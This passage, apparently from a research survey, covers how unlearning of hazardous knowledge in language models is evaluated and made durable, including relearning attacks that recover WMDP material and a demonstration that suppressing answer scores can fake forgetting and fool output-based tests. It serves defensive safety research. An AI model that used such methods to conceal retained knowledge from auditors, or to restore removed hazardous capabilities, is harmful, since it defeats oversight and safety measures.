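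Kaleem scored every forgotten person on each test and calculated the AUROC between each model's scores and the reference's. A value near 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the model from one that never learned the facts. The table gives the results for the suppressed models on both architectures, and for ordinary NPO and RMU on Qwen3.

| Test | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
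| Answers to paraphrased questions | 0.51–0.58 | – | – |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, peak in the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

Answers could not separate the suppressed models from the reference, but all three weight-based tests could. This is partly due to the design. The lens gives the same result on a frozen layer as it did before unlearning, so if it found the answer there before, it was bound to find it again. The experiment shows that these tests detect a block near the output, but they might miss facts that a method hides in some other way.

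Relearning scored lowest of the three tests on the suppressed models. Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half. Kaleem compared this gain with the gain after retraining on people the model had never learned about.

### When probes and relearning disagree

The probe did no better on the RMU model than on the reference, but retraining recovered far more of the held-out facts from the RMU model. Jang and colleagues' probes also missed knowledge that remained in Zephyr-7B after RMU. A developer who stops unlearning once probes fall to chance could therefore release a model that still contains the facts.

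Kaleem draws the same conclusion about NPO, but the evidence is weaker. With 48 people per model, chance alone typically moves an AUROC by about 0.06. The relearning scores of 0.58 to 0.61 are only slightly further than that from 0.5, and the probe's scores at the last layer are just as far from 0.5 as the relearning scores. Probes and relearning disagree mainly on a second scale, where 0 is the never-taught reference and 1 is the model before unlearning. On this scale, NPO scored 0.01 to 0.11 by probes and 0.70 to 0.84 by relearning.

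That scale works poorly for relearning because the model before unlearning already answers every question and can barely improve. This is probably why RMU scored 3.2 on it. Taken at face value, that score would mean that RMU's model relearned the facts better than a model that had never lost them. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so nobody knows how much the result varies between such models. On GPT-2, the two NPO models that met Kaleem's conditions had relearning scores of 0.61 and 0.69, which modestly supports the same conclusion.

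### Answers that become too unlikely

The probability of the right answer was the only signal that identified every unlearned model. A model that never learned about a person should not give the right city an especially low probability, but all the unlearned models did. Their AUROC against the reference was between 0.10 and 0.17. An AUROC far below 0.5 separates two models as well as one equally far above it.

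On Qwen3, the average log-probability of the right city was 23 to 46 nats (natural-log units) below the reference's after NPO, and 7.8 nats below it after RMU. Even the smaller gap means the model gave the right city about 1/2,400 of the probability the reference gave it. Some of this drop is general damage, since NPO also lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 10 to 17 nats for the control people, whom no model had learned about. But on both architectures, it fell further for the forgotten people than for the controls after every method.

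This test needs only token probabilities from the unlearned model and a reference model that was never taught the material. It gives good evidence that the two models differ, but it poorly predicts how much knowledge will come back. On Qwen3, RMU had the smallest gap from the reference but recovered the most, while NPO had a much larger gap and recovered less. This order may be due to chance because so few models were tested, but a developer who relied on the size of the gap would have wrongly chosen RMU.

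Kaleem also tested a rule that counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if hidden states had moved at least 1.5 times as far on the forget set as on the control people. The rule gave the wrong result in cases where the right answer was known. LEACE, a mathematical procedure that removes every linear trace of a concept from a set of hidden states, brought the probe's accuracy to zero, but the rule rejected it on GPT-2 because the ratio was only 1.08 to 1.40. On Qwen3, the rule accepted the last layer of a suppressed model in which 27 of the 28 layers had not changed.

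All of these results come from two very small models and 48 one-word facts that the models had just learned by fine-tuning. Some methods also couldn't make a model forget without damaging it too much. Gradient difference never met Kaleem's conditions on either model, RMU met them only on Qwen3, and two of the three NPO runs on Qwen3 met them only after Kaleem relaxed the limit on damage to general text prediction. In an unpublished earlier version, the software padded short prompts in a way that shifted the position of every word, so a model that knew all the facts appeared to know 38% of them. A tester who looked only at answers could easily have mistaken that for forgetting.

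### What a stable score means

Dorna and colleagues, whose comparison of metrics covered both detection and stability, call these qualities faithfulness and robustness. Faithfulness is the AUROC between models that learned the forget set and models that didn't. Robustness has two parts. If a metric's score is $m$ before 4-bit rounding and $m'$ afterwards, with higher scores meaning more knowledge, then

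$$Q=\min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\,1\right)$$

A score that doubles after rounding gives $Q=0.5$. For relearning, let $\Delta_{\mathrm{ret}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{unl}}$ be the rises in the never-taught reference's score and the unlearned model's score after the same training on the forget set. Then

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{ret}}}{\Delta_{\mathrm{unl}}},\,1\right)$$

If the reference gains 0.1 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, $R$ is 0.25. Dorna and colleagues average each part over many models and combine the results with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. They test each metric only on models that have forgotten according to that metric, so the models differ between metrics, and those used to test a strict metric may be only the most thoroughly unlearned ones.

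*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* extended this comparison to 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models, all made from a one-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU. The Sungkyunkwan team behind it also changed the formulas. Rounding can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whatever it knows, and the original $Q$ counts such a fall as perfect stability. The new formulas penalise movement in both directions:

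$$Q=1-\frac{|m'-m|}{|m'|+|m|},\qquad R=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\mathrm{unl}}-\Delta_{\mathrm{ret}}|}{|\Delta_{\mathrm{unl}}|+|\Delta_{\mathrm{ret}}|}$$

The table gives the results for nine of the 20 metrics, in order of their overall score.

| Metric | Detection | Rounding | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
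| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 | 0.786 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 | 0.774 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.716 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

The depth score, which comes from activation patching, did best both on detection and overall. CKA did worst, largely because one pass of retraining is enough to rearrange the hidden states.

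The relearning column compares how much retraining changes a metric in unlearned models and in the never-taught reference. If retraining raises the reference's score by 0.10, an unlearned model whose score also rises by 0.10 has an $R$ of 1, and one whose score rises by 0.30 has an $R$ of 0.5. A high average therefore means that the metric changes about as much in unlearned models as in a model learning the facts for the first time. A metric that barely reacted to retraining in either model could also score well. The average doesn't show whether the unlearned models with the best scores at the start regained the least, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

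The Sungkyunkwan team nevertheless calls the depth score before any disturbance "a strong predictor" of durable erasure, and suggests that testers could skip retesting models after rounding or retraining. But the team explains the result by saying that one pass of retraining quickly restores a model's answers and hardly changes the deeper knowledge that the depth score measures. If so, the score could stay the same while an adversary gets the answers back. A proper check would compare each model's initial depth score with how much extraction strength or ROUGE it regained. The team measured both on the same 150 models but doesn't report this comparison.

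The team provides a cut-off that others could test. A depth score of 0.77 best separates models that learned the forget set from models that didn't. The team's best-ranked versions of NPO, RMU and SimNPO fall below the cut-off. Its best-ranked versions of AltPO (0.816) and UNDIAL (0.871) pass. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions, adjusted to make the forgotten answer less likely. If the score predicts recovery, the AltPO and UNDIAL models should relearn the facts barely faster than a model that was never taught them.

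Stability scores also depend heavily on the setting. The truth ratio's relearning score was 0.43 in Dorna and colleagues' study, 0.234 with the symmetric formula, and 0.992 in *Open-MMUnlearning*, which used a model that takes images and text. The most reliable metric overall in *Open-MMUnlearning* was BLEU, a measure of word overlap much like ROUGE.

### Forecasting recovery before an attack

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, did compare a measurement taken before an attack with the recovery after it. Their measure, called Concept Fisher or CoFi, uses the Fisher information of each weight, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions on a set of texts are to that weight. If $F_0$ and $F_u$ are the lists of these values before and after unlearning, the shift is

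$$\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}=\frac{\lVert F_0-F_u\rVert}{\lVert F_0\rVert}\times 100\%$$

They calculated it on the forget set, on other material from the same field that the model should keep, and on general text from Wikipedia.

For the attack, they trained adapters for 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned WMDP material, using 50 documents from the forget set and about 60 updates. The table shows each model's shifts before the attack, its remaining general knowledge, and the percentage points of WMDP accuracy it lost to unlearning and regained in the attack. WMDP figures are averages over biology and cybersecurity. Before unlearning, the model scored 65.7% on general knowledge.

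| Method | Shift, forget set | Shift, general text | General knowledge | WMDP points lost | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.03–0.08% | 0.2–0.9% | 66% | about 0 | about 0 |
| DPO | 7.6% | 0.2% | 64.1% | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| NPO | 6.1% | 1.9% | 62.9% | 16.8 | 15.9 |
| SimNPO | 6.6% | 2.2% | 60.8% | 18.3 | 17.3 |
| RMU | 7.1% | 0.2% | 64.7% | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.4% | 0.5% | 61.4% | 30.8 | 30.2 |
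| Gradient difference | 2.8% | 11.4% | 24.0% | 31.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 15.3% | 26.8% | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| LoKU with FILA | 14.2% | 12.2% | 25.3% | 33.6 | 1.2 |

Across the 11 models, those with a larger shift on the forget set tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.03). The correlation was 0.68 without the three models at the bottom of the table. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore don't treat a large shift as a sign of lasting removal. In image classifiers, by contrast, Siddiqui and colleagues found that a larger weight distance went with less recovery.

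A much simpler forecast uses only the accuracy a model lost to unlearning, which can be calculated from the published scores. Among the eight models that kept their general knowledge, ranking by accuracy lost gives exactly the same order as ranking by accuracy regained, a correlation of 1. Over all 11 models the correlation falls to about 0.2, because the other three lost the most accuracy and regained almost none. Those three can be identified by their scores on a test of general knowledge, which were close to the 25% expected from guessing. Two ordinary output scores would therefore have forecast recovery on this model at least as well as CoFi.

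The simple forecast works so well because retraining restored accuracy to within about one point of the original for all five methods that had lowered it without wrecking the model. The 50 documents probably did not teach these models the answers, since the same training added less than a point to the three models that had lost nothing, although those models had less room to improve. The trial therefore included no working model with a lasting removal for the tests to detect. A harder trial would include models that differ in whether they recover, such as those of Xiao and colleagues, some of which stayed close to chance after retraining.

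In the same trial, Ataee and Triantafillou also used only one attack setting, with a low learning rate, and they point out that a stronger attack would recover more. Their claim is about the order of the models, but the relearning results for RMU on TOFU suggest that changing the learning rate could change that order too.

### Collapse mistaken for resistance

Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU with FILA destroyed the model's ability to answer questions on any subject, yet they would look like the safest methods in the table if judged by recovery alone. Ataee and Triantafillou detect this damage by dividing the shift on general text by the larger of the shifts on the forget set and the neighbouring material. The ratio is small if unlearning has affected mainly its target. It was about 0.03 for RMU and about 2.2 for gradient ascent. They call an update "globally destructive" if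 the ratio is 0.75 or higher, a threshold they chose because none of their WMDP models fell between 0.66 and 0.85.

But a collapsed model may still have the knowledge. Gradient ascent also left Zephyr-7B close to guessing, with 26.3% on general knowledge and about 25% on WMDP. The same attack with 50 documents raised its WMDP accuracy by 16.5 points, more than half of what it had lost. The Llama models that regained nothing might also have regained some accuracy after a longer attack.

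*Open-MMUnlearning* reports a similar case. Gradient ascent earned the highest robustness score of ten methods, 0.881, when the researchers combined attacks on the model, its inputs and its outputs. Its general usefulness score was 0.066, compared with 0.444 for a model retrained without the forget set. The retrained model's robustness score was 0.776, so gradient ascent's higher score can't be a sign of better forgetting. The researchers suspect that part of gradient ascent's robustness score comes from a broad loss of the ability to answer.

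A relearning test on a collapsed model is therefore inconclusive until the model works again. A tester could first repair the model by training it on ordinary text unrelated to the forget set, then look for the forgotten facts. Xu and colleagues' experiment on Yi-6B suggests this can work, since unrelated text restored most of the accuracy that gradient ascent had reduced to zero. The never-taught reference should get the same extra training.

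### Retraining as a guide to prompts nobody has tried

A developer who offers a model only through a chat window may care more about prompts than retraining. But testers cannot anticipate every prompt an adversary might invent, as the filler text that defeated ELM showed. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues for evaluating models with attacks that alter the model itself. For unlearning, the reasoning is that knowledge that returns after a little retraining is still in the model, and some untried prompt might reach it.

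A retraining test will probably overestimate how much knowledge prompts can recover. Knowledge removed with RMU returns after fine-tuning, but none of Jang and colleagues' altered prompts restored much of it, so a developer who judged RMU by retraining would have expected too much of those prompts. A retraining test can also underestimate what prompts can recover. An adversary with the weights can also send prompts, so their best attack is at least as strong as the best prompt. But the retraining run a tester tries may be a weak one, and its failure doesn't rule out a prompt that works.

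### A certificate that the retrained model fails

A developer might want a certificate, a set of thresholds that a model must meet to count as having forgotten. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, checked whether such thresholds make sense by applying them to the never-taught reference, which should pass. They taught invented facts to nine small models from five families, with five random seeds each, and trained a matching reference without the forget set for each of the 45 cases. They produced 820 unlearned models in all.

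The original certificate had three requirements. The model must show no leftover knowledge of the forgotten facts. Its loss on the facts it should keep must be at most 0.5 nats. If someone teaches it the forgotten facts again, its predictions on other text must return to within 0.5 nats of those it made before unlearning.

The reference passed all three parts in only one of the 45 cases. The thresholds were at fault, since even the model before unlearning, which had learned every fact it was supposed to keep, met the 0.5 limit on those facts in only four cases, with a median loss of 1.20. Only three of the 820 unlearned models passed everything, which would have looked like a failure of the unlearning methods if nobody had tested the reference.

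The check for leftover knowledge worked much better. For each forgotten fact, the tester subtracts the base model's loss from the unlearned model's loss. The base model was never trained on any of the invented facts. The tester does the same for other invented facts that no model was trained on. If the differences are clearly lower for the forgotten facts, the unlearned model retains some information about them. On question wordings that Yang and Yeung had set aside, this check rejected the model before unlearning in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44.

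The check needs enough facts to work. With four forgotten facts and four unseen ones, there are 70 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. With up to 20 unlearned models to test in each case, the correction for multiple tests requires a p-value of at most 0.0025, so none of the 820 models could have failed, however much it remembered. With 16 unseen facts instead of four, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, or about 0.0002, and 498 models failed.

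Yang and Yeung then tried to fool their own tests. They took the model before unlearning and subtracted 10 from the raw scores of the tokens in the forgotten answers, which left all its knowledge intact. This model passed the check for leftover knowledge in 28 of the 45 cases, because the check flags only answers that are too likely. A second check, which tests whether the answers are about as likely as in the reference, caught most of these. But in 12 cases the subtraction happened to put the answers at roughly the right level, and the model passed every test that relied on its outputs. Yang and Yeung expect that relearning or access to the weights would reveal that the knowledge is still there.

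That result also limits the answer-probability signal. The signal flagged every model in Kaleem's study because the unlearning methods had made the answers too unlikely, but a developer who knew the reference's level could adjust the scores to match it. Kaleem cites a figure from Yang and Yeung as independent support for the signal, but that figure reflects the opposite error. Yang and Yeung found that many models that matched the reference on the wordings used in training still had a loss 2.82 nats too low on new wordings. The answers they were meant to forget were still too likely, a sign that unlearning had missed some knowledge.

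Yang and Yeung replaced the fixed thresholds with a measure of how much never-taught references differ from one another across repeated training runs. The difference was typically 0.93 nats, but it ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 between families. When they allowed each unlearned model to differ from its reference by its family's amount, 38 of the 820 passed. Of these, 29 came from the Qwen family, which had the largest allowance. Only four passed when every family had the smallest allowance. This certificate also does not test whether facts return under retraining, so it does not directly predict recovery.

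On TOFU, the check for leftover knowledge rejected every unlearned model. TOFU's answers are so regular in style that even a model retrained without the forgotten authors had a loss of only 0.5 to 2 on answers about them, while the loss on new questions that no model had learned was about 8. No unlearned model could reach that level, and a model could forget perfectly without reaching it. Yang and Yeung's theoretical result explains this by showing that a tester without a retrained model to compare against can't work out how unlikely the answers should be if the remaining data make the forgotten facts partly guessable.

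### How the tests compare

The table sets out the access each test requires, what it detects, and the evidence that its result before an attack predicts recovery.

| Test | Access needed | What it detects | Evidence that it predicts recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on fixed questions | Prompts | Facts the model gives in reply to those questions | Can't separate suppression from absence. Accuracy lost gave the exact order of recovery in eight working models, but only because nearly everything came back |
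| Truth ratio | Token probabilities | Whether the model still prefers the true answer | Poor: on TOFU, models that pass often relearn quickly |
| Answer probability against a reference | Token probabilities and a never-taught reference | Answers that are more or less likely than they should be | Flagged every unlearned model, but the size of the gap ranked RMU and NPO wrongly in Kaleem's study |
| Linear probe | Weights | Facts that a linear classifier can read from hidden states | Missed facts in an RMU model that relearning recovered |
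| Logit lens | Weights | Answers that the output step can read at earlier layers | Mixed: found a trace after RMU but none after NPO |
| CKA, PCA distance and drift | Weights before and after | How far hidden states moved or changed their arrangement | PCA distance has some value within one method and model, but not across methods |
| Unlearning Depth Score | Weights before and after, and a reference for the full scale | Facts in hidden states that the original model can still use | Most reliable of 20 metrics on detection and stability together, but untested as a forecast |
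| Weight distance | Weights before and after | The size of the update | Useful in image classifiers; correlation of −0.36 with recovery in 30 language models |
| Forget-Retain Alignment Gap | Weights before and after, and sample texts | Whether the update fell on weights specific to the forget set | Reported correlation of −0.78, or about −0.6 when recalculated; ranks common methods poorly |
| CoFi | Weights before and after, and sample texts | Changes in how sensitive predictions are to each weight | Correlation of 0.65 in 11 models; two output scores did at least as well |
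| Rounding to 4 bits | Weights | Updates too small to survive rounding | A clear rise in knowledge shows suppression, but a pass is weak evidence |
| Relearning with held-out facts | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Facts that return without the training data supplying them | Measures recovery directly, but only for the attacks tried |

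## Models that never learned the material, or were rebuilt without it

Yang and Yeung's certificate rejected almost every reference model that had never been taught the material, which they discovered only because they had such models to test. Testers have rarely had them for hazardous knowledge. Some researchers have now trained them by leaving the material out from the start, and others have approximated them with less compute. If one of these models fails a test of forgetting, the test is probably at fault.

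### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on WMDP's biology subjects. Their filter starts with a list of key terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. A small classifier scores the rest, and the filter removes those that score too high. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stronger version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more terms, between 8% and 9% of the data. The weaker version uses the classifier only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens.

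Neither filter noticeably lowered the models' general scores. O'Brien and colleagues also applied Circuit Breakers to the unfiltered model, both alone and with extra training against attacks on its hidden states. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the models treated with Circuit Breakers looked slightly better than the filtered models because they scored lower. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the filtered models scored slightly lower, and no higher than chance. A developer who relied on multiple-choice accuracy, as most studies of WMDP do, would have preferred Circuit Breakers.

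Further training reversed that ranking. The attack was two passes through the WMDP documents, a total of 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted it best, by more than a factor of ten according to O'Brien and colleagues, who also trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. That training quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not change the filtered models' scores. Since the text taught the filtered models nothing that helped with WMDP, the models treated with Circuit Breakers must have regained knowledge they already had, which a tester could only have assumed without a filtered model for comparison.

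O'Brien and colleagues also searched for changes to the hidden states that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes on other questions. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, even in filtered models, but not on fill-in-the-blank ones. They suspect that the search found general tricks for multiple-choice tests. A tester could easily mistake the same result in an unlearned model for hidden knowledge.

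O'Brien and colleagues have released the models, which partly fills the gap in WMDP testing. A tester can now make the unfiltered model unlearn biology and compare it with a model that was never taught it, which nobody can do with Llama or Zephyr. The comparison won't be exact, because the filters deliberately remove too much, so the filtered models have probably missed some harmless biology.

### What filtering does not prevent

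A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The ability to use supplied text is a serious limit on filtering as a safety measure, especially for a model that can search the web, but it isn't a failure of forgetting, since the weights never held the answers.

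Resistance to 10,000 updates is not a guarantee either. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an adversary who can run 100 updates can easily run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than compute, but they did not test how much data a real attack would need.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have not consistently resisted attacks better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no specific knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

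The remaining difficulty is deciding what to remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports better results from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, even with imperfect labels. It still calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because the classifier identifies tokens about a subject rather than the tokens that make a model dangerous.

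### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

A developer who filters training data has to train a separate model for each set of users, and any document the filter misses can teach the model material it was not meant to learn. Gradient routing is meant to solve both problems. Ordinarily, any training text can change any weight in the model, but gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on the text. For example, a document about virology can change only a small group of neurons reserved for virology. After training, the developer deletes that group.

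Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, first tried gradient routing for unlearning on a small model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees or forests. They then retrained each model on 64 of those stories. When they had labelled the whole forget set, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after they corrected for general damage. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat filtering. They attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved neurons can predict stories about trees, an unlabelled story of the same kind leaves less error to correct, so the other weights learn less from it.

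Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version of the method, called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. They then deleted these parts and fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of biology and other articles. They counted how many updates it took for the model to predict biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

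| Model | Updates needed | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtered, without biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtered, also without medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM was also slightly worse at predicting general text, as if it had received about 5% less training, and a weaker model may relearn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training filtered models early, when their general ability matched SGTM's, and then fine-tuned them. Late in fine-tuning, SGTM's curve merged with that of the model filtered only for biology. So SGTM probably matches ordinary filtering, and its small lead in the table may come from its weaker general ability.

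The experiment with missing labels used stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. When 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabelled, the model that remained after deletion performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the effect of the unlabelled data had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas filtering would have left all of it in.

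### GRAM

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The company AE Studio and Anthropic collaborated on the method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which adds a small module for each subject to every layer. Text on virology always updates the virology module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. During training on general text, the method sometimes switches on a random module, so that the shared weights learn to work with or without it. With four modules, a developer can choose among 16 versions of the model after a single training run.

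Roland and colleagues score models by a compute ratio. If a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training, its ratio is 0.6. The table shows how small models trained on children's stories scored on forgotten topics, before and after fine-tuning on 128 passages from each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that pushes the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability on forget-set text.

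| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models had never seen a story on these topics and still scored 0.78, because predicting a story depends mostly on general language. The GRAM and filtered models both gained 0.09 from fine-tuning, while the MaxEnt models returned almost to the level of the ordinary model. The same pattern appeared in models with 800 million parameters, where the subjects to be forgotten were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM's ratio on the forgotten subjects was 0.60 before any attack, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

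A simpler method trains a model on filtered data and then teaches it each subject through a separate adapter, which a developer can leave out. This method did about as well when all the labels were present, but worse when labels were missing or when several adapters were active at once.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, up to five billion parameters, and found that larger models were further behind the ordinary model on forgotten subjects and harder to retrain. They were harder to retrain partly because the attack used about half a million tokens per subject at every size while the training data grew a hundredfold, which made the attack relatively weaker. In a companion post, Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*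 adds that the evaluations measured only how well the models predict text, and that no production Claude model uses GRAM.

### Switching off a single source

Giving every source its own module would be impractical if a developer might have to remove any one of millions of documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) instead let sources share a pool of neurons. In their Wikipedia model, each article activates its own random selection of 100 of the 8,000 pool neurons in a layer, along with 500 neurons that are always active. Information found in only one article tends to be stored in that article's selection, because fewer other articles interfere with it there.

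Ghosal and colleagues used the Harry Potter books to test whether the method resists relearning. With the books' neurons switched off, the model matched one that had never seen the books on three output tests: its loss on the text, its truth ratio, and the length of the shortest optimised prompt that made it recite a passage. When they fine-tuned both models on part of the books, their loss on the rest fell at nearly the same rate. By contrast, fine-tuning an ordinary model that had been unlearned with NPO reversed the unlearning within ten updates.

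But the researchers switched the neurons off instead of deleting them, so an adversary with the weights could switch them back on unless the developer deleted them before releasing the model. In the Wikipedia model, each pool neuron is used for about 75,000 articles, so deleting one article's neurons would slightly damage what the model knows from many others. The damage might not matter after one deletion but could after thousands.

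### Distillation after unlearning

Filtering and routing have to start before training does. For a finished model, a developer can use distillation, which trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of the first, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first examined the limits of output tests. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained.

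The bilingual model now appeared, from its outputs, to have forgotten Korean completely. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the English-only model did. They also trained a student with random initial weights on the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The student and the bilingual model differed mainly in their starting weights, so the bilingual model must have learned faster because it kept knowledge that its outputs no longer revealed. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern.

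In practice, a developer has no English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They applied gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU to the original model and distilled the result into a student with random weights. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs, which don't show the knowledge, but doesn't inherit the weights that still hold it. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a filtered model.

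A poor teacher model limits its student. On arithmetic, the teacher made with RMU had only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it should have kept, and 6.8% on the multiplication and division it should have lost. The teacher made with MaxEnt scored 80% and 1.3%, and its student was harder to retrain than the RMU teacher's student.

Training a student from random weights costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's initial weights to

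$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the unlearned model the noise replaces. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is the unlearned model, and at $\alpha = 1$ nothing of it remains. Distillation then continues until the student has regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on what it should keep, or has gone once through the training data. To score robustness, Lee and colleagues compare models after the same relearning attack, on a scale where 0 is the unlearned model and 1 is a model retrained on filtered data. Larger values of $\alpha$ gave more robustness and took more compute.

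At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance to relearning with 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. This compute is in addition to the original training run, so UNDO saves resources only for a developer who already has a model or can't label enough data to filter the training set. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones, and they could add an unlearning step first with little extra compute.

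The results on WMDP are weaker. Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on Google's public model Gemma-2-2B, using $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. They distilled on text equal to 0.015% of the original training data. UNDO slowed relearning on biology and cybersecurity, but general knowledge scores fell by nearly five points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short distillation, which is plausible but untested. They also had no filtered Gemma for comparison, so the experiment can't show how close UNDO came to removing the knowledge.

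### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

Every approach so far either avoids learning the material in the weights that remain or rebuilds a large part of the model. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, instead try to remove facts from a finished model with small, selective changes. When they used ordinary unlearning on the fact that the capital of France is Paris, the model unlearned that the capital of Spain is Madrid 84% as strongly, because much of the change fell on what the two sentences share, such as the idea of a capital. An adversary can repair these shared parts by training the model on other facts, which also brings back the forgotten fact.

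A layer's weight update is the product of its input and the gradient at its output, and CIR removes the common part of both before multiplying them. For the input, it first subtracts the component along the average input, which leaves $a'$, and then the components along the $k$ strongest principal directions $p_i$:

$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(a'\cdot p_i\right)p_i$$

Sondej and Yang used 24 directions for the inputs and 36 for the gradients. The remaining update applies mostly to what is specific to the fact. They combined CIR with the MLP Breaking loss, which Xiao and colleagues also used later.

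They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP with Deeb and Roger's held-out design. They report that CIR lowered post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are large mainly because Circuit Breakers barely lowered accuracy. The held-out fifth is also small, with about 22 questions on biology and 33 on cybersecurity. Xiao and colleagues report more useful figures, in which accuracy after CIR and retraining stayed close to chance on biology but not on cybersecurity.

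Some of the accuracy regained on cybersecurity questions may not come from recovered knowledge. Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions where retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the others. The models had probably learned to pick long answers, the kind of pattern Feng and colleagues warned about. Retraining a filtered model in the same way would show how much this raises accuracy, but Sondej and Yang did not have one.

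They also propose an early warning sign, the increase in loss on general text. Unlearning that raised this loss by less than 0.1% tended to survive retraining, while unlearning that did more damage was usually reversible. A developer could use this measure to predict recovery for methods where the pattern holds, but it can't be a general rule, because UNDO does far more damage and still resists relearning. This may be because UNDO repairs the damage by training on outputs that don't contain the forgotten knowledge, whereas an adversary trains on related facts.

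### Where the tests agree

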